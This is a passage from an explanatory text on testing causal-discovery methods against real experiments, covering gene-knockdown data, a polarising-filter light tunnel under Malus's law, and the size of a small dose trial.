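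De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest stricter forms of composition, such as checking whether applying several interventions one at a time gives the same image as applying them all at once. False causal models also have these properties, so even the stricter tests cannot validate a counterfactual.

### Checks against real experiments

An experiment directly tests a mechanism's predictions about interventions. Schultheiss and Bühlmann applied their partial test to a dataset of gene activity in human cells, with 10,691 measurements of undisturbed cells and about 152,000 of cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of a particular gene (a knockdown). Schultheiss and Bühlmann ran their method on the undisturbed cells only and used the knockdowns to check the results.

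For one target gene with three predictors, the model as a whole failed decisively. FOCI selected one predictor in 41 of 50 runs and the others in 22 and 19, so the method rejected the first predictor's effect and approved the other two. The knockdown results were consistent with this. Reducing any of the three predictors changed the target, but reducing the target clearly changed only the rejected predictor. This suggests a feedback loop between the two genes, which an additive noise model without loops cannot represent.

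For four of six such targets, the method approved exactly the predictors that the knockdowns supported. For one it approved none, and for the other it seems to have approved some wrongly. These six were favourable cases, because Schultheiss and Bühlmann reported only targets with at least one predictor that the target did not appear to influence. For many other genes, the knockdowns suggested feedback with every predictor, and the method was of little help.

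Physical devices allow a cleaner check because the true mechanism is known. The Causal Chambers are devices built for this purpose, and one of them is a light tunnel with polarising filters. By Malus's law, the share of polarised light that passes through a filter depends on the difference between two angles:

$$\text{share} = \cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

This is a hard test for any mechanism that is additive in the parents. If an experimenter sets both angles at random over a half-turn, the average share of light transmitted is one half at any fixed value of $\theta_1$ or of $\theta_2$. The best additive model therefore predicts one half whatever the angles are. Its residuals are independent of each angle alone, so only a test on both angles together rejects it. An intervention also shows that the model is wrong, because turning one filter 90 degrees from alignment cuts the light from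 full strength to nothing.

Asanuma tested EML-CD, which adds up one-parent formulas, on six variables from the light tunnel. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.444 for finding the correct arrows in the causal graph, and a linear method scored 0.273. The score does not measure whether EML-CD recovered the mechanisms, which it could not have done here because it is additive.

Even if a method succeeds on a light tunnel, it takes a trial to show that the method has learned the right mechanism for a drug. A small trial in older patients could be enough. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, randomly assigning 20 older patients to each dose would measure the effect of the second unit to within about 0.6 points. That is precise enough to tell whether the second unit produces a gain of 1.1 points, as the additive model predicts, or a loss of 1 point, as in the split mechanism.
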